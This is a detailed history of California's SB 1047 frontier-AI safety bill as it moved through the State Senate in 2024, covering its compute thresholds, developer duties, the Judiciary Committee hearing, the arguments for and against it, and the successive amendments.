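# California SB 1047 in the State Senate, February to May 2024

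## The bill as introduced, and who was behind it

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a California bill to impose safety duties on the developers of the largest artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024, and the State Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. It never became law because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a later version that September. The bill aimed to prevent a narrow class of disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. It covered models mainly based on how much computing was used to train them. Training is the process in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Engineers measure this computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and Wiener's bill set the threshold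 at 10^26 operations.

### From outline to bill

Wiener had outlined the idea five months earlier, in September 2023, when he unveiled SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. It was an intent bill, which declares what the Legislature means to enact but cannot yet move through the normal process. Lawmakers use such bills to collect comments before they write the full text. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by his office, described a plan under which frontier developers would tell the state how they would test their models and respond to signs of danger. They would also face strong liability for damage from foreseeable risks. Cloud companies would have to know which customers were renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, and the state would build CalCompute, a public computing cluster in its university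 system. Industry Insider's *AI Bill Could Create State Agency to Regulate the Tech* reported that the outline left open whether a new agency or an existing one would be the regulator.

The announcement of SB 294 tied the duties to computing power but gave no figure. A figure came from President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023). The order told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, until the department set its own technical conditions. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and it covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. SB 1047 adopted the 10^26 and 10^20 figures but not the biological one. Wiener told KQED, in *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, that his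 legislation draws heavily on the order. This part of the order required companies to report what they were doing, including the results of safety tests. The California bill would have gone much further by telling them what precautions to take.

Wiener chose the number because it lay just beyond what anyone had built, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing. He wrote that the largest models to date had probably used about 10^25 operations, and that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing used to train it. Tests of existing models had found warning signs but no capabilities dangerous enough to meet the bill's definition. He therefore thought it sensible to start checking at models that used ten times as much computing.

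Senator Scott Wiener's office publicly announced the bill on 8 February, a day after its formal introduction and on the day the federal government launched a consortium to develop AI safety measurements. The announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, argued that California had to act because Congress was paralysed and the future of Biden's order was in doubt. It said that training a model at the threshold would cost more than $100 million and promised that startups would have no new obligations.

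### Three co-sponsors with different aims

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member whose name is on it. California calls that member the author and uses "sponsor" for the person or group that brought the author the idea or the language (Micheli 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). In *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, LeBov and Micheli (2023) tell lobbyists that sponsoring a bill makes them in effect an extension of the legislator's staff. Critics of the practice complain that legislators may not fully understand bills that outsiders hand them. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors, whose aims help explain why one bill dealt with both bioweapons and cloud-computing prices.

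The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supported the bill out of concern about catastrophic risk. Its parent organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had organised the one-sentence statement of 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In its letter to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Center relied on a warning from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, that it was no longer obvious that systems more capable than the best then available could not copy themselves autonomously or cause catastrophic harm.

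Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, described the bill as a protection for her generation and future ones, and welcomed young people's role in shaping it. In its letter, the group focused on the practical safeguards (testing before release, cybersecurity, limits on dangerous uses, and monitoring after release) and stressed that none of the burden would fall on smaller startups and academics.

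Economic Security California Action cared most about who gets to use the technology. Its release, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), puts the public cloud in the headline and the safety rules lower down. The group objected to market concentration, telling the Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to cloud computing and to large models while owning businesses that depend on both, so they can favour some customers over others. The September 2023 outline included CalCompute, the public cloud, but not the price rules. Those rules fit this co-sponsor's argument so well that it probably helped shape them, though the public record does not show who drafted which clause.

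The announcement also carried endorsements, the best known from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on machine learning. Hinton called the bill "a very sensible approach" and wanted legislation "with real teeth". Bengio considered it a major step towards the requirements he had recommended to legislators. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, also endorsed the bill. So did Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programs, who worried about foreign adversaries stealing a powerful model. Two startup founders were also on the list. They were Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup* and co-founded Answer.AI, and Evan Conrad, who founded the San Francisco Compute Company. The list included no company then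 training models near the threshold. At least one industry group, the Chamber of Progress, soon opposed the bill, according to POLITICO.

### Which models, and which dangers

The rest of the bill depends on a few definitions. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the text as introduced, defines a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or one that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models. A further clause covers a model that falls short on a particular benchmark but has similar general capability. These additions kept the bill from becoming outdated as training became more efficient. Because the text contains no exemption for small companies, with these additions the promise to startups depended on what such performance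 cost in 2024. DLA Piper's *California’s SB-1047* (2024), a law firm's briefing for clients, called the threshold extremely high and noted that no existing model was known to have met it.

A "hazardous capability" is the capacity of a covered model to enable any of the following harms, where the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
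- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes if a human did them;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill compares what people could do with the model to what they could do without it. If a terrorist could get the same help from a library, the model would not have the capability in the bill's sense. But a capability counts even if it appears only after outside experts have trained the model further or otherwise modified it to bring the capability out. A developer therefore could not pass a model as safe merely because it refuses dangerous requests, if someone could remove the refusals.

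The bill's central concept was the "positive safety determination", a developer's finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. Most of the duties applied only to original models. This version defined a "derivative model" as a copy of another model, modified or not, or a combination of a model with other software. Derivative models needed no determination of their own, but the original developer had to consider them.

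### The developer's duties, in order

Before training a model, a developer would have to decide whether it could make a positive safety determination, taking into account all "covered guidance", which meant standards from the federal standards institute, the new state office and other standards bodies, as well as industry best practice. The bill also offered an easier route. A developer could make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had one, including another company's, or than a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. A developer that made the determination would have to certify its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury.

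A company that could not rule out the danger could still train the model, but only with safeguards. It would have needed cybersecurity strong enough for the risk, including the risk from the most sophisticated attackers, to prevent anyone from stealing the weights or tampering with them. It would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives. This covered only machines in the developer's custody or control, including rented ones, so the developer would not have had to shut down copies that strangers ran on their own computers.

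A developer would also have to write and follow a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would stop such a capability from causing critical harm. It would have to specify which tests and results would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and describe the conditions that would require a shutdown. Senior staff would be responsible for carrying it out. The developer would have to review the protocol every year, give the state a copy, and send an updated copy within ten business days of any change. Even after doing all this, a developer could not begin training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical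 harm.

After training, a developer without a determination had to test the model's capabilities, following its own protocol, to see whether it could now make one. If so, the developer had to certify compliance to the state, with the test methods and results, within 90 days and no later than 30 days after putting the model into wide use.

If the developer still could not, it could release the model under certain conditions. It would have to put in place reasonable safeguards to stop people from using the model, or a derivative, to cause critical harm, and set reasonable requirements for those who built on it. It would also have to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that anyone investigating a disaster could trace the model's actions to the model and to the user responsible. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill used the word "unreasonable"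 to limit both training and release, but gave no numerical or technical measure of it. The requirement to guard against misuse of derivatives would most burden companies that publish their models' weights, because they give up control over how others use and modify them.

Developers of models still without a determination would have to file a certificate of compliance each year, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certificate would have to describe any hazardous capabilities the model had or might have, and assess the risk that the protocol would not be enough.

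Every developer of a covered model would also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. Incidents included theft or escape of the weights, failure of the controls on a hazardous capability, unauthorised use of such a capability, and sustained unsafe behaviour by a model acting on its own. A determination that overlooked a foreseeable risk would not release a developer from its duties. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute or the state office had already identified it by the time of release. The introduced text had no clause protecting developers who made an error in good faith and reported it promptly, though the amended version that went to the Judiciary Committee had one.

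### Cloud providers, prices and employees

Under the bill, operators of large computing clusters would also have to record the identity, business purpose, payment details, contact information and internet addresses of any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model. They would have to check this information every year, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut the cluster down in an emergency. The list of customer data follows the one in the Federal Register almost word for word. The bill applied these checks to all such customers, whereas Biden's order aimed them at foreign users of American cloud services.

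A "computing cluster" for this purpose is a set of connected machines with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. No real cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, and at half that speed the training would take a little over three weeks. The definition therefore covers clusters that can produce a covered model quickly, but not slower ones. A cluster a tenth as fast would need about 116 days at full capacity, which is well within the length of a serious training project. Its operator would have had no duty to check the customer, though the developer would still have had all of its own duties.

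The bill as introduced would have required cluster operators, and developers that sold access to covered models, to publish uniform price schedules and refrain from unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct. These rules were unrelated to hazardous capabilities and applied even to a model that its developer had certified as safe. They did not expressly allow discounts for universities or public bodies, though the amended version described in the Judiciary analysis did.

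The bill also barred developers from preventing employees from reporting suspected violations of the safety duties to the Attorney General, and from retaliating against those who did. Developers had to inform everyone working on covered models of these rights. Because the bill relied so much on companies' own findings about their models, employee reports were one of the few ways the state could learn that a finding was wrong.

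### The Frontier Model Division and CalCompute

The state would act mainly through a Frontier Model Division inside the California Department of Technology. The division would review the yearly certifications, publish summaries and anonymised incident reports, and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also accredit outside auditors, propose jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability, and appoint committees on open-source AI and on AI emergencies. Fees from developers would pay for its work.

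The division's power lay in its guidance, which developers had to take into account when making a determination and implement when they could not make one. The division, though small, could have used that guidance to add detailed requirements to the statute over time. The bill did not require it to approve models before training or release.

CalCompute, the part of the bill that Economic Security California Action advertised first, was the part least certain to happen even if the bill became law. The Department of Technology would commission consultants to study the public cluster's scope, costs and rules for choosing projects, and then to create it. But the section would take effect only if a later state budget funded it, and the bill itself appropriated no money. Private donations could help pay for the cluster.

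### Enforcement

Under the introduced text, the Attorney General "shall" sue if there is reasonable cause to believe that someone is violating the law. (The Judiciary analysis describes the amended bill as authorising a suit.) A court could issue injunctions, order a full shutdown, order the developer to delete the model and its weights, award damages to those harmed and impose civil penalties. If a company had set up its corporate structure to avoid liability and that structure would hinder recovery, the court would hold its affiliates liable.

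The bill caps penalties at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. If a model cost $100 million to develop, including $30 million in salaries, the maximum fines would be $7 million and $21 million. A company able to spend that much on training could probably absorb the fine, and losing the model would hurt it more.

Senator Scott Wiener's office told the public that the Attorney General could act if a developer caused severe harm through irresponsible behaviour or posed an imminent threat through negligence. The bill's text went further, because it required harm or an imminent threat for injunctions and for deletion of the model, but not for civil penalties. On a plain reading, a developer that skipped its protocol or filed no certificate could have faced a penalty even if nobody was hurt.

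### The route through the Senate

SB 1047 was one of many AI measures in its two-year session. *California at the Forefront* (2024), the California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's background paper for a hearing on 21 February, lists forty from that session, on subjects from deepfakes to health insurance. Some had already failed.

The Senate Rules Committee sent the bill to two policy committees, Judiciary and Governmental Organization, on 14 February, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). Under the procedure in the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*, both had to approve it. Because the bill would cost the state money, it then had to pass the Appropriations Committee before going to the floor, where it needed votes from 21 of the 40 senators. Wiener, the bill's author, amended it on 20 March, before any committee had heard it, so the Judiciary Committee considered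 a somewhat different text on 2 April from the one he had announced.

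## The Judiciary Committee hearing of 2 April

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard SB 1047 on the afternoon of 2 April 2024. The committee's chair, the Democrat Thomas Umberg, called it one of the most important bills of the year and expected California's rules to become the rules for the whole country, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). He still kept to the usual limits of two main witnesses a side and two minutes each. Much of the argument was therefore in a 38-page analysis by the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), who quoted the letters for and against the bill and answered some of them.

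Wiener began by accepting three amendments the committee had requested. One aligned the bill's definition of artificial intelligence with those in other bills, and another added co-authors. The third removed the words "in 2024" from the first part of the definition of a covered model, where the drafters had left them by mistake. Read literally, those words could have limited that part to models trained in 2024. None of the amendments changed what developers would have to do.

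Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, then 19, spoke first for the bill. She said society had failed to rein in social media, and she pointed to OpenAI's new tools for generating video and imitating voices. The tools showed how fast the field was moving, but the bill did not cover fake video or cloned voices. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund focused more on the harms the bill covered, warning of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and new biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Wiener had also brought Chris Painter, the policy director of the testing group METR, to answer technical questions, but no senator asked him any.

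Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and Jess Miers of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, spoke against the bill. The transcript gives Miers's name as "Jess Meyers", but the association's campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, spells it "Miers".

### Two letters, nine opponents

Umberg remarked that the committee had received only two letters in opposition, along with "a bazillion phone calls". The staff analysis lists nine opposing organisations, but eight of them had signed the same letter. CalChamber (2024) sent it on 26 March for itself and seven other associations, including TechNet and groups representing advertisers, manufacturers and software companies. Chamber of Progress (2024) had written separately on 11 March.

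But the number of opposition letters understated the industry's unhappiness. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, wrote to Umberg the day before the hearing. It asked for a thorough rewrite of the bill without declaring itself opposed, and the analysis does not list BSA. The staff listed 41 supporters, including the three co-sponsors, and described them as "a host of tech companies and labor organizations". The only union body on the list is a district council of iron workers, and many of the other supporters are AI safety groups.

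### Could a developer train a model at all?

The coalition's most serious charge was that the bill would make it impossible to train frontier models. Daylami wrote that developers have to train a model to test it, but that the bill would not let them train it until they had made a positive safety determination. She called this "a perpetual catch-22".

The committee's staff replied that she had misread the text. The bill required a developer to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination. A developer that decided it could not could still train its model after putting the required safeguards in place. The staff expected most developers to be in this second group, given how capable these models might turn out to be.

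The staff were right about the wording, but their answer does not refute a weaker form of the objection. The bill also forbade training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained despite the safeguards, so a developer would still have had to judge the danger of a model that did not yet exist. Miers made roughly this point at the hearing when she said that developers would have to anticipate risks before anyone knew what the model could do. In explaining the threshold, Wiener had cited predictable gains in average performance, but he told the staff that performance on any one task is harder to predict. Helping to build a weapon is more like a single task, so his explanation gives her point some support.

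CalChamber and BSA also objected that developers would have to certify their determinations under penalty of perjury, and so could face criminal charges over terms the two groups considered ambiguous. The staff described the requirement but did not discuss this objection.

### Imagined threats, or the wrong target

Chamber of Progress had told the committee that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats" with "no basis in reality". The staff responded by citing the industry's own statements and commitments. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the US Senate that it was vital for companies to test powerful models, internally and externally, before releasing them. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, had promised the White House in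 July 2023 to do such testing and protect their models' weights.

This is a good answer to the claim that legislators had invented the danger. It does not show how likely the danger was, and a voluntary promise to test before release is much weaker than a legal duty that begins before training. Miers did not repeat the letter's language. She acknowledged that the bill raised "legitimate concerns" but argued that it regulated the wrong people, because it targeted the makers of models and did not address harmful uses.

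All the industry letters made some version of that argument. CalChamber wanted liability to fall on the user who intended the harm, especially where someone had "jailbroken" a model (got round its protections). BSA wanted the bill to cover high-risk uses such as decisions about housing, jobs, credit and health care. That would have made it a different bill, because unfair decisions about loans have little to do with mass-casualty weapons. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan already had a bill on algorithmic discrimination, which Wiener praised at the hearing. Punishing the user happens after the harm, while SB 1047 was meant to prevent the most destructive uses from becoming possible. BSA did have a point, however, when it noted that a developer often cannot see how its customers deploy a model, and so may be badly placed to prevent what they do with it.

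### Vague standards, and a supporter who wanted stricter ones

The staff conceded the most on the objection that the bill was vague. CalChamber asked how close to a hazardous capability was too close, what a "reasonable margin for safety" was, and which "industry best practices" counted as guidance that developers had to follow. It also pointed out that the bill would require developers to report a model's "unsafe behavior" but did not define "unsafe".

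Wiener answered that the list of guidance was deliberately open-ended, because the field was changing and nobody could yet name every standard or the bodies that would write them. The staff accepted this reason but still thought the language "arguably overly vague". They wrote that "reasonable" is an ordinary standard in negligence law, but that the bill relied on it so often that its meaning became unclear. They also asked who would decide which benchmarks were commonly used. Wiener promised to keep working on these issues.

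The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but thought it too weak. The nonprofit, which was behind a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, wanted the committee to remove the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and for crimes by autonomous models. It considered the figure "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in early testing. It also wanted property damage to count when a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill counted only mass casualties in those cases.

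The institute's other main request was for outside audits. The bill only recommended them "as appropriate", and the institute did not want large companies "grading their own homework". It proposed either giving the Frontier Model Division the power to audit developers or requiring independent audits. The staff liked this idea and wrote that relying on independent audits "may be critical". The staff took no position on the $500 million floor. When the subject came up at the hearing, Wiener said only that a higher or lower number was a fair topic for discussion.

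### Would the threshold be obsolete within a year?

CalChamber predicted that the bill's computing thresholds would "become obsolete within a year". It also argued that size was a poor guide to risk, since a small model built for harm could be more dangerous than a large one built carefully. Umberg had heard the same prediction and asked Wiener about it. Wiener pointed to the clause covering models of similar performance and said that if the bill were too precise, "then we lock ourselves in".

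The prediction was wrong about the date. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, identifies Grok-3 as the first model estimated to have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, eleven months after the coalition's letter. Growth had been slightly slower than the trend suggested, since Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* had expected the top models to pass the threshold in 2024.

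Wiener's next bill on the subject, SB 53, followed Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the work of an expert group the governor had convened (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). It became law in 2025 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California's legislators evidently still found useful. It reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

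The coalition's worry looks better founded over a longer period. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027, with estimates ranging from 10 to 80, and that more than 200 would by 2030. It also warned that a fixed threshold could become hard to administer after a few years. The projections leave out models that nobody has announced, and they do not show whether small models are dangerous.

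### Sacramento or Washington

The coalition argued that AI safety was a federal matter. Biden's order already required reports from developers, the federal standards institute was writing guidelines for testing, and a state law with its own concepts, such as "hazardous capability", would add to a patchwork of rules.

Wiener asked how many laws Congress had passed on social media and data privacy. He recalled his 2018 net neutrality bill, when lobbyists had also told him to wait for Congress. Six years later, Congress had still not acted. He said it could override California's law at any time. His reply addressed the argument that the state should wait, but not the cost to companies of following two sets of rules in the meantime, although the staff noted that SB 1047 was broadly in line with Biden's order.

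Dave Min, a Democrat with a background in banking, worried that the state might lack the competence to regulate AI. Federal bank regulators pay well and recruit the best people, he said, and nobody was pleased with how California's regulators had handled the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. He added that companies might treat compliance with a weak state law as a formality, then cite the law to argue that the federal government should leave the matter to the states. Wiener replied that his bill was much less intrusive than bank regulation. It required neither a licence nor government approval before a company trained or released a model, though some people had urged him to include both. It set rules for testing, and the Attorney General could sue companies that broke them.

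Roger Niello, a Republican, doubted that any one state could prevent this kind of harm. He said the dangers would remain if the other 49 states and the rest of the world did nothing. Wiener said he would prefer a treaty but that California was a sensible place to start because so much of the industry was there.

### Whether the bill favoured large companies

Umberg asked the opponents how a bill aimed at the biggest developers could help those developers. Miers answered that the bill regulated "non-derivative" models. She described a derivative model as one already on the market and a non-derivative model as one that a new entrant had built independently. She argued that the duties would therefore fall on newcomers and form a "regulatory moat" around established firms.

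Contrary to Miers's argument, the bill counted a model as derivative if it was built from another one, whoever made it. If Google had trained its next large model from scratch, that model would have been an original and carried the full duties, while a startup that adapted an existing model would have had few or none. The opponents also disagreed with each other about derivative models. Chamber of Progress complained that they got special treatment, while CalChamber complained that the bill swept in "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". A more ordinary version of Miers's argument still holds, because a new company training a model above the threshold would find compliance harder to afford than Google would.

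She also argued that the threshold would not protect small firms for long, because new entrants might soon reach 10^26 operations under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing hardware doubles in power about every two years. But on that rule alone, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would still cost about $50 million in 2026. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the largest training runs have grown mainly because companies roughly tripled their spending on them each year, which startups can rarely do.

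Wiener rejected the whole argument. He said that Chamber of Progress counted Google, Meta and Amazon among its members, and that the complaint that the bill would favour big companies tended to come from big companies. He added that he represented perhaps the largest concentration of AI startups in the world and would not put them at a disadvantage. The membership list was a reason to suspect the argument but did not refute it. Umberg called the concern legitimate and asked the opponents for "language, not a concept" that would protect startups. Wiener offered to have Calvin respond, but Umberg preferred to wait for the wording. Wiener then said he was not promising any amendment on this point, because he did not think the claim was true.

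### Umberg's list of repairs

Before leaving for another engagement, Umberg went through the problems he and Wiener had already discussed in private, so that the answers would be on the record.

| Issue | Umberg's concern | Wiener's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-in | The state could not have everything working by 1 January 2025, given its budget and its own technology. | Some parts could wait, but the safety testing duties had to start very quickly. |
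| Changing the metric | A number fixed in 2024 might soon be the wrong one. Could the Frontier Model Division change it? | He had not considered this but was happy to discuss it. |
| "Reasonable cause" | The bill let the Attorney General sue on "reasonable cause", which is not a defined legal term. | He agreed. The bill should define the phrase or drop it and let the Attorney General sue in the usual way. |
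| Joint liability | An American firm 1 percent at fault might pay for everything if the firm 99 percent at fault was overseas. | He wanted to stop firms escaping because someone else was mostly to blame, but would add limits for extreme cases. |
| Good-faith errors | One clause protected honest mistakes, while another withdrew protection from unreasonable determinations. | The two clauses needed harmonising. |
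| Jury instructions | The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the courts, normally writes these, not a state agency. | He would not step on the council's toes. |
| Punitive damages | The bill did not provide for them. | Any appropriate remedy should be available, for instance against someone who built a model to shut off the country's water. |

Of the changes discussed, a phase-in and limits on joint liability would have eased the burden on developers, while punitive damages would have increased the amount they could owe. The power to change the metric could have helped or hurt them. Umberg said that Wiener had committed to resolving "all these things", and Wiener confirmed it. Neither man proposed wording for any of the changes that afternoon.

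### Nine votes to none

Aisha Wahab, a Democrat who had worked in technology, gave the bill its warmest support. She said that government always lagged behind the industry and that the bill was a framework to start from. She called half a billion dollars in damage "a very high threshold" and moved the bill. María Elena Durazo, also a Democrat, praised Wiener's courage but wanted the bill to say much more about equity, since millions of Californians still had no internet connection. Wiener pointed to CalCompute, the pricing rules and the protection for whistleblowers, but acknowledged that these were not quite what she was asking for.

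Min said he would vote for the bill and urged Wiener to consider a version limited to what the state could do well. Niello said he could not support the bill as it stood, but respected the effort too much to oppose it. He also recommended *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL acts on its own and kills astronauts. The bill covered that kind of danger, but Wiener had not mentioned it when he told the committee about weapons, cyberattacks and damage to infrastructure.

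The committee passed the bill by nine votes to none. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee Roll Calls* (2024) shows that all nine Democrats voted in favour and that the two Republicans, Niello and the vice-chair, Scott Wilk, did not vote. Wilk presided over the end of the discussion and gave no reason for abstaining. A bill needs a majority of a committee's full membership, here six of eleven, so an abstention has the same effect on the result as a vote against, but it does not put the senator on record as an opponent.

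Five of the nine senators who voted yes (Ben Allen, Angelique Ashby, Anna Caballero, John Laird and Henry Stern) said nothing about the bill during the discussion. Umberg, who returned later to cast the ninth vote, had made his support conditional on fixes that nobody had yet written. The motion sent the bill, with its three minor amendments, to the Governmental Organization Committee.

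## How the text changed, and what critics outside the Senate said

Umberg got his wording within two weeks. On 16 April Wiener published a heavily revised bill that addressed most of the chairman's list, dropped the term "positive safety determination" and, in a few places, required more of developers. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between the bill's introduction and the floor vote, of which this was the third. Wiener made three of the five himself as author's amendments, which do not need a committee vote on their merits.

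| Date | Who made the change | Main changes to the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Wiener | New definition of AI; a separate test for models that perform like one trained "in 2024"; protection for a "good faith error" |
| 8 April | Judiciary Committee | "In 2024" cut from the first test for a covered model; AI redefined as an "engineered or machine-based system" |
| 16 April | Wiener | "Limited duty exemption" in place of "positive safety determination"; "may" in place of "shall"; most of Umberg's repairs |
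| 30 April | Wiener | No substantial change to the definitions or to the duties before training |
| 16 May | Appropriations Committee | No substantial change to the definitions or to the duties before training |

### Two meanings of "in 2024"

On 20 March Wiener split the definition of a covered model into two tests. The first covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The second covered a model trained with enough computing that it could reasonably be expected to perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. He also dropped a clause covering models that fell short on one benchmark but were about as capable overall. The Judiciary Committee then cut "in 2024" from the first test but left it in the second, as the State of California's text of 8 April shows.

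In the second test, the phrase served to fix the standard of comparison. Developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing, so matching a 2024 model takes fewer operations each year.

If training became twice as efficient every year, a developer in 2027 could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 1.25 × 10^25, close to the amount used for the largest models that existed when Wiener introduced the bill. A training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would then cost about $12.5 million, even if the price of computing did not fall. Some startups can raise that much, so Wiener's promise that startups would have no new obligations would have weakened over time. The wording was still in the bill on 16 May, and the Assembly replaced it in June with a $100 million cost test.

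No Senate version of the bill covered CalChamber's example of a small model built for harm. The second test relied on benchmarks of general performance, and a model made only to design toxins might do badly on those.

### Defining artificial intelligence

Wiener and the committee rewrote the definition of AI twice in three weeks. The introduced bill described a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", close to the definition in federal law. On 20 March Wiener switched to the approach of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The committee's version of 8 April added the words "engineered or", which also appear in the federal standards institute's definition. It also covered systems that "may operate" with varying levels of autonomy, rather than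 those "designed to operate" that way.

The committee's staff wanted a shared definition because dozens of AI bills were moving through the Legislature, according to the State of California's analysis for the hearing. The choice of definition hardly mattered for SB 1047, because the amount of computing determined which developers had duties, and any model trained with 10^26 operations would almost certainly meet all three definitions.

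### From determination to exemption

In the 16 April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), Wiener renamed the bill's central concept a "limited duty exemption". The new name was more accurate because a developer that qualified would be exempt from most of the duties.

He also made the assessment before training optional. Until then a developer had to determine whether its model passed the test, but under the new wording it "may determine" this. A developer could skip the assessment and comply with the full set of duties instead. One clause, apparently overlooked in the redrafting, still referred to a "positive safety determination" after training, a term the bill no longer defined.

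A developer still had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) quotes the same standard from the version that the Senate passed on 21 May.

The change from "shall" to "may" removed whatever basis the "catch-22" objection had. Three days after the Judiciary hearing, CalChamber (2024) still wrote that the bill would require developers "to make a positive safety determination before initiating training", and called its requirements "confusing and infeasible". The committee's staff had already corrected that reading. The weaker objection, that developers would have to judge a model before it existed, applied to every version of the bill.

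### Clearer in some places, stricter in others

Wiener addressed some of the complaints about vagueness. He removed standards recognised by academic and nonprofit experts, and those set by standards organisations, from the guidance that developers had to follow. The remaining guidance counted only if it concerned the safety risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities. By 16 May the reporting duty no longer used the word "unsafe", which CalChamber had wanted defined, and a model's unprompted behaviour counted as an incident only if it "materially increases the risk of a hazardous capability being used".

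But he also added an open-ended duty. Developers without an exemption would have to take any "other measures that are reasonably necessary" to prevent or manage hazardous capabilities, both before training and before release. When deciding what was necessary, they would have to consider guidance from standards organisations, which he had just removed from the main list. The changes therefore did little for companies worried about vague standards.

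Wiener expanded the bill's perjury provisions against the industry's wishes. They already covered certifying an exemption before training, and the new text extended them to the certificate due after testing and the annual certificate of compliance.

A new provision would require developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for employees to report violations, and to give each person who made a report a monthly update. Directors and officers without a conflict of interest would receive the reports at least once a quarter. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on hazardous capabilities would have the same protection as employees.

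Wiener did not adopt the mandatory third-party audits that the Future of Life Institute had asked for. The bill still called for third-party audits only "as appropriate", and he added the word "optional" to the state's scheme for accrediting auditors.

### What became of Umberg's list

Of the seven points that Umberg had raised, Wiener resolved five on 16 April, dealt with one in part and left one alone.

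| Issue | Text of 16 April | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-in | No later starting date for developers' duties | Not made |
| Changing the metric | The Frontier Model Division issues guidance on thresholds by 1 July 2026 and reviews it at least every two years | Partly made |
| "Reasonable cause" | The Attorney General may sue on "finding" a violation | Made |
| Joint liability | No general rule; joint liability only for affiliates whose corporate structure was meant to avoid liability and would frustrate recovery | Made |
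| Good-faith errors | An error reported in time does not make an exemption "unreasonable" | Made |
| Jury instructions | The division proposes them, and the Judicial Council may adopt them "at its discretion" | Made |
| Punitive damages | A court may award them | Made |

The division's guidance on thresholds would have helped companies interpret the definition of a covered model, but the 10^26 figure was in the statute, so only the Legislature could have changed it if it had turned out to be wrong. The bill also had no phase-in. Umberg had assumed that the law would start on 1 January 2025, so developers might have had to comply for eighteen months before the state explained which models it covered.

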